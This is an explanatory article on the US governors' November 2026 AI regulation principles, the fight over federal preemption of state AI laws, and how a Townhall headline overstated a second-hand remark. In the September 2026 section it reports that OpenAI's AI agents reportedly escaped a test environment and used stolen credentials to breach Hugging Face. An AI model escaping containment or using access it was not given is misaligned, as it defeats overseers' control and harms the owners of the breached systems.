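# Criticism of the US governors' bid for a role in AI regulation, November 2026

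## Federal preemption and the dispute over state AI laws before November 2026

On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association (NGA), the bipartisan body of US state and territorial governors, published principles for dividing the regulation of artificial intelligence between the federal government and the states. Two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, led the council that drew them up (NGA, *Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026). The next day, Charles reported on the conservative news site Townhall that the governors were demanding a say over a technology they admit they do not understand (*Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, 2026).

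All 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted or enacted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), while Congress passed no significant AI law. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override many of those state laws, and state officials of both parties have resisted.

### Preemption, floors, ceilings and moratoriums

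Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes how courts apply preemption.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law, for example by providing that no state may regulate the safety testing of AI models. Courts infer field preemption, without such a provision, when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room, as they have held for nuclear safety. If Congress built a licensing system covering every step in the training of a powerful model, a court might strike down a state's separate licence on the same reasoning. Conflict preemption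 occurs when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. If a federal law required an AI developer to keep certain test results secret and a state law required the developer to publish them, the federal law would override the state law.

In every type of preemption, judges look for the purpose of Congress. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, though Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. Congress can also add a savings clause to a statute to protect certain kinds of state law from preemption. These principles all require a federal statute to interpret, and there is no comprehensive one on AI, so judges have very little basis for finding a state AI law preempted.

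A federal law can set either a floor or a ceiling for state law. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed. If federal law gave AI developers fifteen days to report a serious accident, a state could still require a report within three. A ceiling bars states from going further, so no state could set a deadline shorter than fifteen days. Mondaq's *Bipartisan AGs Urge Congress to Shut Down Federal AI Preemption* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has asked that any federal AI law be a floor.

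A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, whether or not a federal standard replaces them. Under a ten-year moratorium, a state might have to stop enforcing its rules on AI hiring tools even though Congress had written no rules of its own.

Supporters of federal preemption in any industry usually argue that it makes rules uniform and draws on the expertise concentrated in federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment and are closer to their voters. The complaint that governors do not understand AI is a version of the expertise argument, which was used in other industries long before AI.

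None of these doctrines lets a president displace state law by executive order, which directs the federal government's own staff. A president can send government lawyers to argue in court that a state law is unconstitutional, attach conditions to grants where Congress has allowed it, and ask agencies to regulate within powers they already hold. Congress has to pass a statute, or an agency has to issue a valid regulation under one, to displace a state law such as a requirement that chatbots identify themselves as machines.

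### The moratorium and its defeat, 2025

Supporters of preemption began in Congress, where House Republicans in 2025 added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget package that carried much of Trump's agenda. A bill of that kind can pass the Senate by simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions with no real bearing on the budget. In June the Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet networks in poorly served areas. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *The moratorium fight continues* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the new appropriation "a fig leaf".

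The redraft did not win over its Republican critics. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene accused the bill's drafters of "destroying federalism for 10 years", Senator Josh Hawley wanted the provision removed, and Senator Marsha Blackburn also criticised it. About 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republican, asked Congress to remove it. Transformer noted that the Texas legislature sent an AI bill to the governor the same week.

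Then 17 Republican governors wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, in a letter published by the Republican Governors Association. They praised the bill for cutting taxes and securing the border, but asked the leaders to strip out "one small portion" that would undo the states' work. The laws they cited were modest. Arkansas had prohibited sexually explicit AI images of real people and protected residents from the use of their likeness without consent. Utah required disclosure when someone is interacting with AI. A legislature can write such rules without knowing how a model works internally, and the governors did not claim to know. They argued that they had already protected people and that Congress was about to stop them. Cox signed the letter, but Braun, who would later lead the NGA's council with him, did not.

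In July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) attributes the Senate proposal to Texas Republican Ted Cruz. The senators rejected a long ban in a budget bill, with no accompanying federal standard, so the vote does not show that 99 of them opposed all forms of preemption. Supporters of preemption renewed their effort within five months.

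### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to block state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. He had also considered suing states and withholding federal money from them, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). A draft executive order leaked on 20 November, then seemed to stall while Congress tried to block the state laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

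Attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia wrote to congressional leaders opposing the plan. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025) reports their warning of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated. The Democratic attorneys general of New York and North Carolina led the effort with their Republican counterparts from Utah and New Hampshire. They pointed to scams, chatbot outputs that feed delusions, and AI tools that engage children inappropriately. They also argued that sweeping preemption could keep states from reacting quickly to new dangers.

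In a radio interview with Inskeep, *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox says states should retain power to regulate AI*, Cox gave a Republican version of the argument, supporting both fast AI development and state regulation of its use. He accepted the administration's premise that AI is "a global arms race" with China and Russia, and he wanted the data centres and the nuclear plants to power them. But on what AI does to children, families and schools, he was "very worried about any type of federal incursion" into state powers.

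Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gives three grounds for acting against state laws. The first is that a patchwork of fifty regimes is hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. The second is that some states require companies to embed "ideological bias" in their models, with Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as the example. The third is that some state laws reach beyond state borders into interstate commerce.

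Trump then used most of the tools a president has:

- The attorney general was to set up, within 30 days, an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and the same 90 days to declare the states on that list ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after paying for networks, as far as federal law allows.
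- Other agencies were to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's not passing such a law, or agreeing not to enforce it.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

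The draft bill was not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the bill, and the sections on lawsuits and broadband money have none.

Lawyers were sceptical that the executive order could override state laws. Crowell & Moring wrote in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) that the order is neither law nor self-executing, and that state laws would probably stay in effect even while the government sued. Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, found it unlikely that the agencies had a legal basis for broad preemption and advised companies to plan to keep complying with state law. Gibson Dunn advises the businesses that preemption would relieve, so its caution carries some weight.

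David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that federal power over interstate commerce was enough to override the states. John Bergmayer of the nonprofit Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time", as The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) reports. Congress could use its commerce power to preempt state AI laws. But without an act of Congress, the government has to persuade a court, one law at a time, that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

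### What came of the order

The agencies missed their 90-day deadlines of 11 March 2026. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found that the FTC guidance, the Commerce list and the broadband conditions had not been published. The missing list also delayed other steps, because the broadband penalty applies to states on the list and the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days start only once Commerce has published it.

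The Justice Department moved faster, asking on 24 April to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed on 9 April to stop Colorado's law. The department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and its complaint did not mention effects on other states. The government could have brought the same equal protection claim without any executive order.

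In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps decide on a job, a loan or similar matters, and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. It is hard to say how far federal pressure brought about the change. According to Addicting Info's unsigned explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*, industry had heavily criticised the original law and Colorado had already delayed it. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that in July the administration was still citing the repealed law in a proposal against state AI laws.

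The department took xAI's side again in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Constantin (2026) reported the filing in August in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The filing set the administration against a law much like the Arkansas one that the Republican governors had called common sense a year earlier. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. That ruling leaves the free speech question open. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company appealed.

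Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that the broadband money, about $20 billion, was still on hold in June, when the agency in charge promised guidance "this summer". On 30 September the states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of it, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Such a threat may deter a legislature even if no one carries it out, and a count of lawsuits or lost grants would not show that effect.

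The White House issued a legislative framework in March 2026, and in June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a House draft, the Great American AI Act. Neither had become law when the governors published their principles.

### The appeal of September 2026

By autumn some state officials were instead urging Congress to regulate AI. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, lists 26 signatories to the appeal: 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), published on 24 September, undercounts the states by one in its headline, although the article names New York and 23 others. All the signatories were attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, and no governor signed. The attorneys general of Maryland and North Carolina signed,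 but those of Indiana and Utah, the home states of the NGA council's two Republican leaders, did not.

The attorneys general were responding to a July breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office, OpenAI's AI agents carried out the breach, and the company admitted within a week that they had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to get in. The attorneys general asked for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, government investigation of AI incidents with public findings, safety decisions free of profit pressure, and international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence. They wanted Congress to set a federal floor soon, and they insisted that it leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal one. Calling for a national AI law therefore doesn't imply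 support for preemption, since both supporters and opponents of preemption ask for national rules.

The coalition called itself bipartisan, but *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) identifies only one Republican in it, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, had responded to the same breach by writing to OpenAI rather than Congress. They demanded that the company preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. Oklahoma was the only state to sign both letters.

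## What the governors asked for

### How the council came about

Moore announced the group on 1 October 2026, seven weeks before its first publication. He had become chair of the National Governors Association (NGA) at its summer meeting, with Braun as vice chair, according to the association's *Highlights from the 2026 NGA Summer Meeting* (2026).

Moore said he formed the group because Washington had failed to act. Associated Press' *Wes Moore Forms Bipartisan Governors Group on AI, Citing Federal Inaction* (2026) reports an interview he gave after speaking at an innovation conference in Baltimore. He criticised Congress for leaving Washington until after the midterm elections without dealing with AI. He also criticised Trump, who had met AI executives at the White House that week and signed a voluntary accord with them. It called for internal and external reviews, and Trump praised the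 industry for "tremendous self-policing". Moore called the meeting a "billionaire boys club" and asked who in the room had argued for transparency or guardrails.

Moore said the White House and Congress had "a unique leadership role", and that in the absence of that leadership governors could not "just sit on our hands". He was arguing for the states to fill a gap, not for them to take over, and his argument would weaken as soon as Congress passed a law. By November the governors were asking for a role that would continue alongside a federal law.

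In the month before the announcement, the governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had already issued executive orders or taken other steps to set standards for AI. The two Republicans the Associated Press lists as active, Cox and Greg Abbott of Texas, had cracked down on data centre development, which is different from setting rules for models. Moore was on the ballot in Maryland that November, and has said he is not running for president.

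Stein and Cox joined Moore and Braun at the head of the group, which took the name Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. The name is closer to the White House's language than to Moore's criticism of the White House. The National Governors Association said the November principles were meant to help states build a shared national approach, make state frameworks more consistent, and inform the incoming Congress as it writes a federal framework. The first two purposes are directed at the states themselves. The governors partly accept the complaint from supporters of preemption that state laws form a patchwork, but they want the states to reduce the differences voluntarily.

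### The six principles

The governors' other principles depend on their division of roles. *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a split between development and use. Washington would deal with the national and international risks that arise while companies are building AI. States would stay free to look after their residents and to set rules, within their own responsibilities, for what people and organisations do with AI. Charles reports that the governors also want federal leadership on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation. Under this split, the federal government would deal with a new model that could help someone attack the power grid, while a state would deal with a landlord's use of the same model to screen tenants.

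Many cases are harder to place under the governors' formula. It does not settle, for example, who should regulate a companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. A state legislature would see this as child protection, which is plainly its responsibility. But the company may be able to comply with a state rule only by retraining the model, which would turn a rule on use into a rule on development for the whole country.

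The governors want both federal and state governments to "Advance innovation AND protect the public". They argue, in a passage Charles quotes from the document, that the United States will not win the technological race if the public doubts that AI is safe or that it will bring benefits. This makes the administration's own goal a reason for safeguards. Cox said, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety." But governments sometimes do have to choose. A mandatory safety review could delay a release by two months, for example, and the principle doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable, so almost any sponsor of an AI bill could claim to satisfy it.

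The governors also want help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. In the announcement, Moore went further, saying workers should have "a voice in deployment of new technology", which would give them some influence before an employer brings in a system. Braun instead talked about states preparing their workforces and governments for AI. The two ideas are compatible, but a union would care a great deal which one a state adopted.

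The states had already begun their share of this work. The National Governors Association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* describes a separate group that was to meet bimonthly, hear from national experts and deliver a roadmap to governors in November 2026. The roadmap was to cover AI's likely effects on work, existing state and federal policy, options for governors, and ways for state governments to reorganise their own workforces. The federal government's share is less clear. If Congress told the states to run retraining programmes, the governors would expect Congress to pay, because the NGA has a long-standing policy against unfunded mandates.

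The governors want safeguards to match credible, evidence-based risks, and they want governments to review those safeguards regularly as the technology changes. Moore gave a good reason for such reviews in October, when he said that parts of an AI executive order he signed in 2024 were "antiquated now". A state can cite the demand for evidence to support a rule on chatbots after documented harm to children, but a company can also cite it to oppose a rule aimed at a danger that no one has yet observed. For the gravest risks from frontier models, there may be no good evidence until an accident happens. The principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or who decides.

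The governors ask the federal and state governments to avoid duplicate and conflicting rules. Duplicate rules waste money because a developer might have to describe one security breach on a federal form and again on several state forms. Conflicting rules are worse, since a developer cannot obey both. Governments could eliminate the duplication without preemption, for instance by agreeing on a single report that federal and state officials share.

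The last principle is that rules should not favour larger companies or keep smaller ones out of the market. An independent audit might cost a start-up about as much as it costs a company with billions in revenue, so a uniform requirement would burden the start-up more. Trump had cited this burden in the executive order, but a state could also relieve it by exempting small firms.

### Reviews, incident reports and a say for the states

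Two of the requests are specific enough for Congress to turn into law. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that the governors want independent safety reviews of advanced AI models and want developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. A post on X that Charles reproduces describes the reviews as "independent evaluations or audits of frontier AI models". An evaluator tests the model, for example by checking whether it will help write malicious software, but an auditor may only check whether the company followed its own safety procedures, so a dangerous model could pass an audit.

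These requests would also produce the evidence on which the governors want to base safeguards. Without outside tests and incident reports, officials would depend largely on what developers chose to publish. The voluntary accord already promised external reviews, so the governors would add most by making the reviews compulsory and having someone other than the developer choose the reviewer. As reported, the requests do not settle either point, nor do they specify which models count as advanced, whether a bad result could stop a release, or who would receive the incident reports and how quickly. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September were more specific about incidents and wanted government investigations with public findings.

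The governors also asked Congress to consult the states before it acts. This is the "say" in Charles's headline, and it is a modest demand for a right to be heard in the drafting, without a veto over the result. The NGA also expects consultation on matters other than AI. Under its standing policy, federal agencies must consult the states and the NGA before issuing rules that affect state authority, and the association counts a failure to do so heavily against a proposal.

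### The Principles of Federalism

The governors also warned that they will judge any attempt to preempt state AI laws against the NGA's Principles of Federalism, a general policy from 1993 on relations between Washington and the states. The NGA revised the policy in September 2026, shortly before Moore announced the council. Stateline's *Governors and lawmakers say they’re getting serious about states’ rights* (2026) reported in August that the dispute over AI regulation was one reason for the revision, along with control of the National Guard. Stein worked on the new text with Phil Scott, the Republican governor of Vermont. The revised policy lists AI among the emerging areas of possible conflict.

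The test in the National Governors Association's policy starts from the position that preemption "must be the exception rather than the rule". Congress should act only on problems that are national in scope and that states, alone or in regional compacts, cannot handle adequately. It must state clearly that it means to preempt, and it should displace state law only as far as a clearly stated national objective requires. The governors "highly" discourage preemption in areas of traditional state responsibility, and their list includes education, public health and safety, family law, contracts, torts and business regulation. Most state AI laws fall under at least one of these. When Congress does preempt, the governors want it to:

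- accommodate what states have already done, where possible;
- let states with stricter standards keep enforcing them;
- let states with similar standards keep those too;
- let states enforce the national standards.

The governors will accept federal minimum standards (a "floor") but resist federal limits on stricter state rules (a "ceiling"). They would probably accept a federal law that made developers test frontier models, left stricter state requirements in force and allowed state officials to sue violators, but would not have accepted the 2025 moratorium.

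Trump's executive order fails the governors' test for a different reason. The governors hold that only an act of Congress may preempt state law. This is stricter than existing law, which also lets a valid agency regulation do so. They also insist that conditions on federal grants be set in statute, related to the programme's purpose and proportionate. Trump's threat to withhold broadband money over state AI laws came from an executive order, and those laws are only weakly related to the programme's purpose of laying rural internet cables.

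An earlier version of the National Governors Association's policy already called preemption an exception and protected stricter state standards. The September revision added the rule that only Congress may preempt state law and the demand that states be able to enforce national standards. It also added public health and safety, torts and general business regulation to the list of traditional state responsibilities. But the governors softened the text in two places. They now ask Congress to accommodate earlier state actions only "where possible", and they dropped a guarantee that states could keep similar standards "without change".

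The test has a large exception, because the governors say federal action should not preempt state action "unless the national interest is at risk". Supporters of preemption argue that it is at risk because state laws will slow American companies in a race with China. A senator who believed this could vote for a ceiling and claim to have respected the policy. The governors would then have to argue about whether state laws slow the companies down, which the test does not settle.

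The test also fits poorly with the division of roles. Under the Principles of Federalism, a state that already makes stricter demands on developers could keep them after Congress had legislated, even though Washington would be in charge of the risks of development. The governors have said that they will judge preemption by the Principles of Federalism, so they would probably give Washington the lead on development without giving up the state laws already in force. The November principles therefore offer much less to a company hoping for one national rulebook than the phrase "national risks" suggests.

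None of this binds Congress. The National Governors Association accepts in the same policy that states cannot nullify federal law. If Congress passed a ceiling over the governors' objections, they could criticise it, challenge it in court and decline to spend state resources enforcing it.

### The Bloomberg interview

The four governors took a mild line in public. On the programme Bloomberg This Weekend, they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with the states on national standards that avoid conflicting rules, Stanciuc reports. This leaves room for a bill that overrides some state laws. The 17 Republican governors who wrote to Congress in 2025 did not offer that, and asked it to strip out the moratorium altogether. Cox signed that letter, but he could take both positions consistently because the moratorium came with no national standard. The four governors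 also acknowledged that they do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it, according to another post that Charles reproduces.

Cox is pressing the point under a president of his own party. He told Stateline in August that it is easy to champion states' rights when the other party controls Washington, and that he was proud of Republicans who still believe in them "even when the president is doing things that they want". John Dinan, a Wake Forest University political scientist who advised the NGA on its federalism policy, said both parties have used federalism opportunistically, depending on who held national power, but he now sees strong agreement across the parties on a larger role for the states. It is unclear whether Moore and Stein would be as protective of state law under a Democratic president.

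### Whom the principles speak for

The National Governors Association announced the principles as its own, but it credited the council with developing them and called them "policy recommendations". Moore said in the announcement that governors "from across the country" agree that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and that humans must stay in control. Governors could agree on those points and still disagree about independent audits or the test for preemption.

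The Principles of Federalism have a firmer status. Once the NGA's executive committee adopts them, they are permanent NGA policy until the committee amends or revokes them. Moore and Braun lead the committee, and its members include Stein, Cox, Scott, Jeff Landry of Louisiana and Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma. Because only the committee votes on the Principles, a governor outside it may never have endorsed them.

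The November principles are most safely read as the position of four governors, published with their association's backing. Republican governors have already split once over AI regulation, in response to the 2025 letter. Governors can sign or veto AI bills but cannot pass them, so even a governor who supports every principle still has to persuade a legislature.

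## The Townhall article and the source of its headline

Townhall, a conservative site that carries both news and opinion, published Charles's article in its news section on the afternoon of Monday 23 November. The site lists him among its news writers, separately from its columnists. The article's full headline is "Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI. They're Demanding a Say in Regulating It Anyway." WCBM, a talk-radio station in Moore's home state of Maryland, reposted the article under the same headline.

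The headline contains two factual claims, that the governors admitted they don't understand AI and that they are demanding a say. The word "anyway" adds an argument that people who don't understand a technology shouldn't ask to regulate it. The article itself is mostly news.

### What Charles reported

Charles opens with the release of the governors' principles and their call for Congress to include them in its discussions. He quotes Cox on innovation and safety, then the governors' passage on public trust and the technological race. Next he embeds a post on X by Ahmad Shah Mohibi about how well government understands AI. He then returns to the principles and reports the areas where the governors want federal leadership and their warning about preemption.

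Turning to Congress, Charles reports that Obernolte hopes to pass a bipartisan AI bill before the end of the year. He embeds another X post, in which a user called Choblin summarises the governors' requests and their division of powers in neutral terms, and then describes the draft bill. He next covers the Trump administration's efforts against state AI laws, including its March call for legislation and its December 2025 threat to broadband funding.

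Charles does not argue in any of these passages that the governors are unfit to regulate AI. He lets them make their case in their own words, and a reader who skipped the headline would get a fair idea of what they wanted. Where the headline uses "demanding," the text uses the milder "calling for" to describe the governors' bid for a place in the discussions.

He also quoted from and linked to the governors' document for the warning about preemption, but he relied on Mohibi's post for the charge in the headline.

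### The remark behind the post

Mohibi posted on 22 November, the day the NGA released the principles. He wrote that the association was issuing them even as four governors acknowledged that "they do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it". He did not quote or name the governors, or say where they had spoken. Charles does not say where the shortened link at the end of the post leads.

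The most likely occasion is the four governors' interview on Bloomberg This Weekend, which Stanciuc had reported by Monday morning. The number of governors and the timing fit. Mohibi's wording also reads like an answer to a host's question, such as "Do you think government understands AI well enough to regulate it?", though this is a guess.

Without a transcript or recording, the remark remains second-hand. If the governors were answering a host's yes-or-no question, a "no" is a weaker admission than a statement one of them volunteered. One governor may have answered while the others nodded, or each may have given a separate answer with its own qualifications. "Government" could mean Congress, the whole federal government, or every level of government, including the four governors' own administrations.

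Moore directed his other comments that week at Washington. Curi (2026), in *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money*, reports on an interview Moore gave to Mike Allen, co-founder of the news site Axios, at the Maryland State House. Moore complained that a fast-moving technology "is being protected at a snail's pace". He blamed money for the delay, saying that the people who should be protecting the public are also profiting, and pointed to members of Congress who trade stocks. After the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, he wanted Congress to treat AI oversight as an "emergency" in the first 100 hours of Democratic control.

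Moore probably doesn't think that government should wait until it understands AI better, since he set a deadline of 100 hours. Earlier in 2026 he also signed a law against deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video in campaign advertising, and in September he published a framework that would hold companies accountable for releasing dangerous models. If he did give the answer that Mohibi describes, he probably meant that government has to catch up quickly. He would then have been criticizing Washington as much as admitting that government is behind.

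The same interview is a reason to be careful about attributing one opinion to all four governors. Asked whether regulation would let China win, Moore told Allen, "This is not a question of U.S. versus China." But the principles he had just published appeal to winning the technological race, and Cox has called AI a global arms race. The four could agree on a document and still see the problem quite differently, and may also differ on how much government understands.

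### How the wording changed

The Townhall headline makes a stronger claim than Mohibi's first sentence, and makes it about different people. Townhall's one-line summary of the article, the kind that search engines and social networks show beneath a headline, is milder than the headline.

| Where the wording appears | Who lacks understanding | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Mohibi's first sentence | Government | Enough understanding to regulate AI |
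| Mohibi's second sentence | Officials | Full understanding, so far |
| Townhall's one-line summary | The governors | More than a "limited understanding" |
| Townhall's headline | The governors | Any understanding |

Mohibi himself made the first change to the claim, moving from what government understands to AI systems that officials "do not yet fully understand". Almost anyone could admit to not fully understanding these systems, including an engineer who builds them. Townhall then turned his remark about government into one about the governors personally, and dropped every qualification in its headline.

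The resulting claims need different evidence. To show that the governors do not understand AI, a critic would need evidence about the four individually, such as that they could not explain how a company trains a model or why a chatbot invents facts. Mohibi's post contains no such evidence. A governor could know the subject well and still think that government as an institution does not understand it.

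The claim that government as a whole does not understand AI is also too broad for the evidence. Federal and state governments employ many people, some of whom may understand AI very well but have little influence over a legislature. The governors reportedly had a narrower doubt, about whether government understands AI well enough to regulate it. This is the only one of the three claims that the evidence supports, and that evidence is secondhand. Mohibi may have added the "yet" himself, although it would suit governors who want to regulate AI now and revise the rules as they learn.

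The governors' own statements are consistent with the narrow claim. In the National Governors Association's announcement, Braun said that states were "moving quickly to ensure" that their workforces and governments were ready for AI, which implies that the work is unfinished. Moore had conceded in October that parts of his own 2024 executive order on AI were already out of date. Both men were admitting that government is behind, but not that they don't understand the technology. By then the concern was widespread. The Associated Press wrote in October that warnings from technology executives had tested the ability of governments "at all levels" to respond nimbly.

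The headline has some justification. Governors run state governments, so if they meant government at every level, they were partly talking about themselves. A governor who believes the state's own agencies do not understand AI is also admitting to a shortage of good advice. Headlines have to be short, and Charles may not have chosen the words, since editors often write them. But "Governors Doubt Government Understands AI Well Enough to Regulate It" would have been shorter than Townhall's headline and much closer to Mohibi's post.

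### The article's other facts

The rest of the article is mostly accurate, with a few slips. Charles describes Moore and Braun as the council's leaders, joined by Stein and Cox, but the National Governors Association lists all four as leaders. Choblin's post, which Charles embeds further down, is correct on this point.

Charles introduces Obernolte as a Republican from California's 23rd district who chairs the House Republican Policy Committee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Endorses Rep. Jay Obernolte for California's Twenty-Third District* (2026) supports the district but not the chairmanship, for which Charles is the only source here. Obernolte matters here because he is a sponsor of the main preemption bill. His chairmanship is less important, since the committee works on the party's positions and does not send bills to the House floor.

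Charles's account of that bill could mislead readers in two ways. The draft's three-year preemption applies to state laws on the development of AI models. Charles writes that the draft would allow federal preemption of state AI laws for three years and would "also" bar states from passing laws aimed at model development, which sounds like a general ban plus a second one, although he adds that states would stay free to regulate the technology's use. He also treats the Great American AI Act as a bill built on the June draft, but the draft already had that name in June, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

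Charles also states without attribution that the draft would create a federal framework for governing AI, which opponents dispute. In June, more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states, told Congress that the draft would override state laws on developing AI models "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quotes their letter, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released. Both descriptions come from people with a stake in the bill, and Charles would have done better, in a news article, to attribute the sponsors' version to them.

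Charles gets the events and months of the administration's efforts right. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) confirms the call for preemption in March, and CNN's *Inside Politics* (2025) covered Trump's executive order the day after he signed it in December. But Charles's phrase "federal broadband funding" is too broad, because the order threatened only part of that money.

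These errors don't consistently favour the governors' critics. Leaving Stein and Cox out of the leadership doesn't affect the argument, and a reader who thought the preemption was broader than it is might well sympathise with the governors. The headline's error does favour the critics, because it presents a doubt about institutions as a personal failing.

### Mohibi's own criticism

Mohibi's post is a commentary on the governors' principles, and its conclusion differs from the headline's. He called the contrast between issuing principles and doubting government's understanding "the central policy problem", but he did not suggest that the governors should stay out of AI regulation. He thought that the principles "may help create a common starting point", and that effective regulation would depend on turning broad ideas into rules that can keep pace with the technology.

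This is a better criticism than the headline's, because anyone can check it against the document. The principles do not specify, for example, how much evidence a safeguard needs or which models count as advanced, and a regulator would have to settle both. Moore would probably accept the point about pace, since one priority in his September framework was for regulation to keep up with the technology.

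Mohibi was less accurate about the states' role when he wrote that "states are being asked to set rules" for systems that officials do not fully understand, because the governors are seeking that role themselves. They would leave Washington the lead on development, where a lack of technical understanding would probably do the most harm. Whether states understand enough to regulate the use of AI is a narrower question than the one Mohibi raised.

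## Does limited understanding disqualify governors from regulating AI?

The argument implied by Townhall's headline, which Charles never makes in the article itself, would have to go roughly like this:

1. The governors do not understand AI.
2. People who do not understand a technology should not regulate it.
3. So the governors should not regulate AI.

The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes both true. If it means being able to explain why a model gives a particular answer, the governors probably can't do that, but the engineers who build the models often can't either, so under the second premise nobody could regulate AI. If it means knowing enough about AI's effects on people to write a sensible rule, the second premise is hard to deny. But someone still has to show that the governors lack this knowledge,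 and a second-hand remark about whether "government" understands AI doesn't show that.

Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, once said something close to the headline. In her 2024 State of the State address, she declined to "preach like I know a lick about AI". She added that new technologies can be dangerous if people use them irresponsibly, and promised that Alabama would make sure people used AI properly. The National Governors Association's *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the passage with approval and lists Alabama among 20 states whose executive branches had acted on AI since August 2023. Ivey was not one of the four governors behind the November principles, and the speech is more than two years old, so it is not evidence about them. But she plainly thought she could be responsible for a technology she didn't know much about, which the second premise denies.

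### Fifty regulators with few experts

The argument is stronger if it concerns the number of regulators and their staff rather than what four people know. Suppose that each state has a 5% chance in a given year of passing a badly mistaken AI law. The chance that at least one of the fifty does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If Congress were just as error-prone but legislated alone, the chance would be 5%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the states as independent when they copy each other's bills, but fifty legislatures would still be more likely than one to pass at least one such law.

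This matters more because a bad law can hurt people outside the state that passed it. A developer that can't easily build a separate model for one state may follow that state's rule everywhere, especially if the state is as big a market as California. The legislature's mistake would then affect the whole country, and voters in the other 49 states couldn't vote out the legislators responsible.

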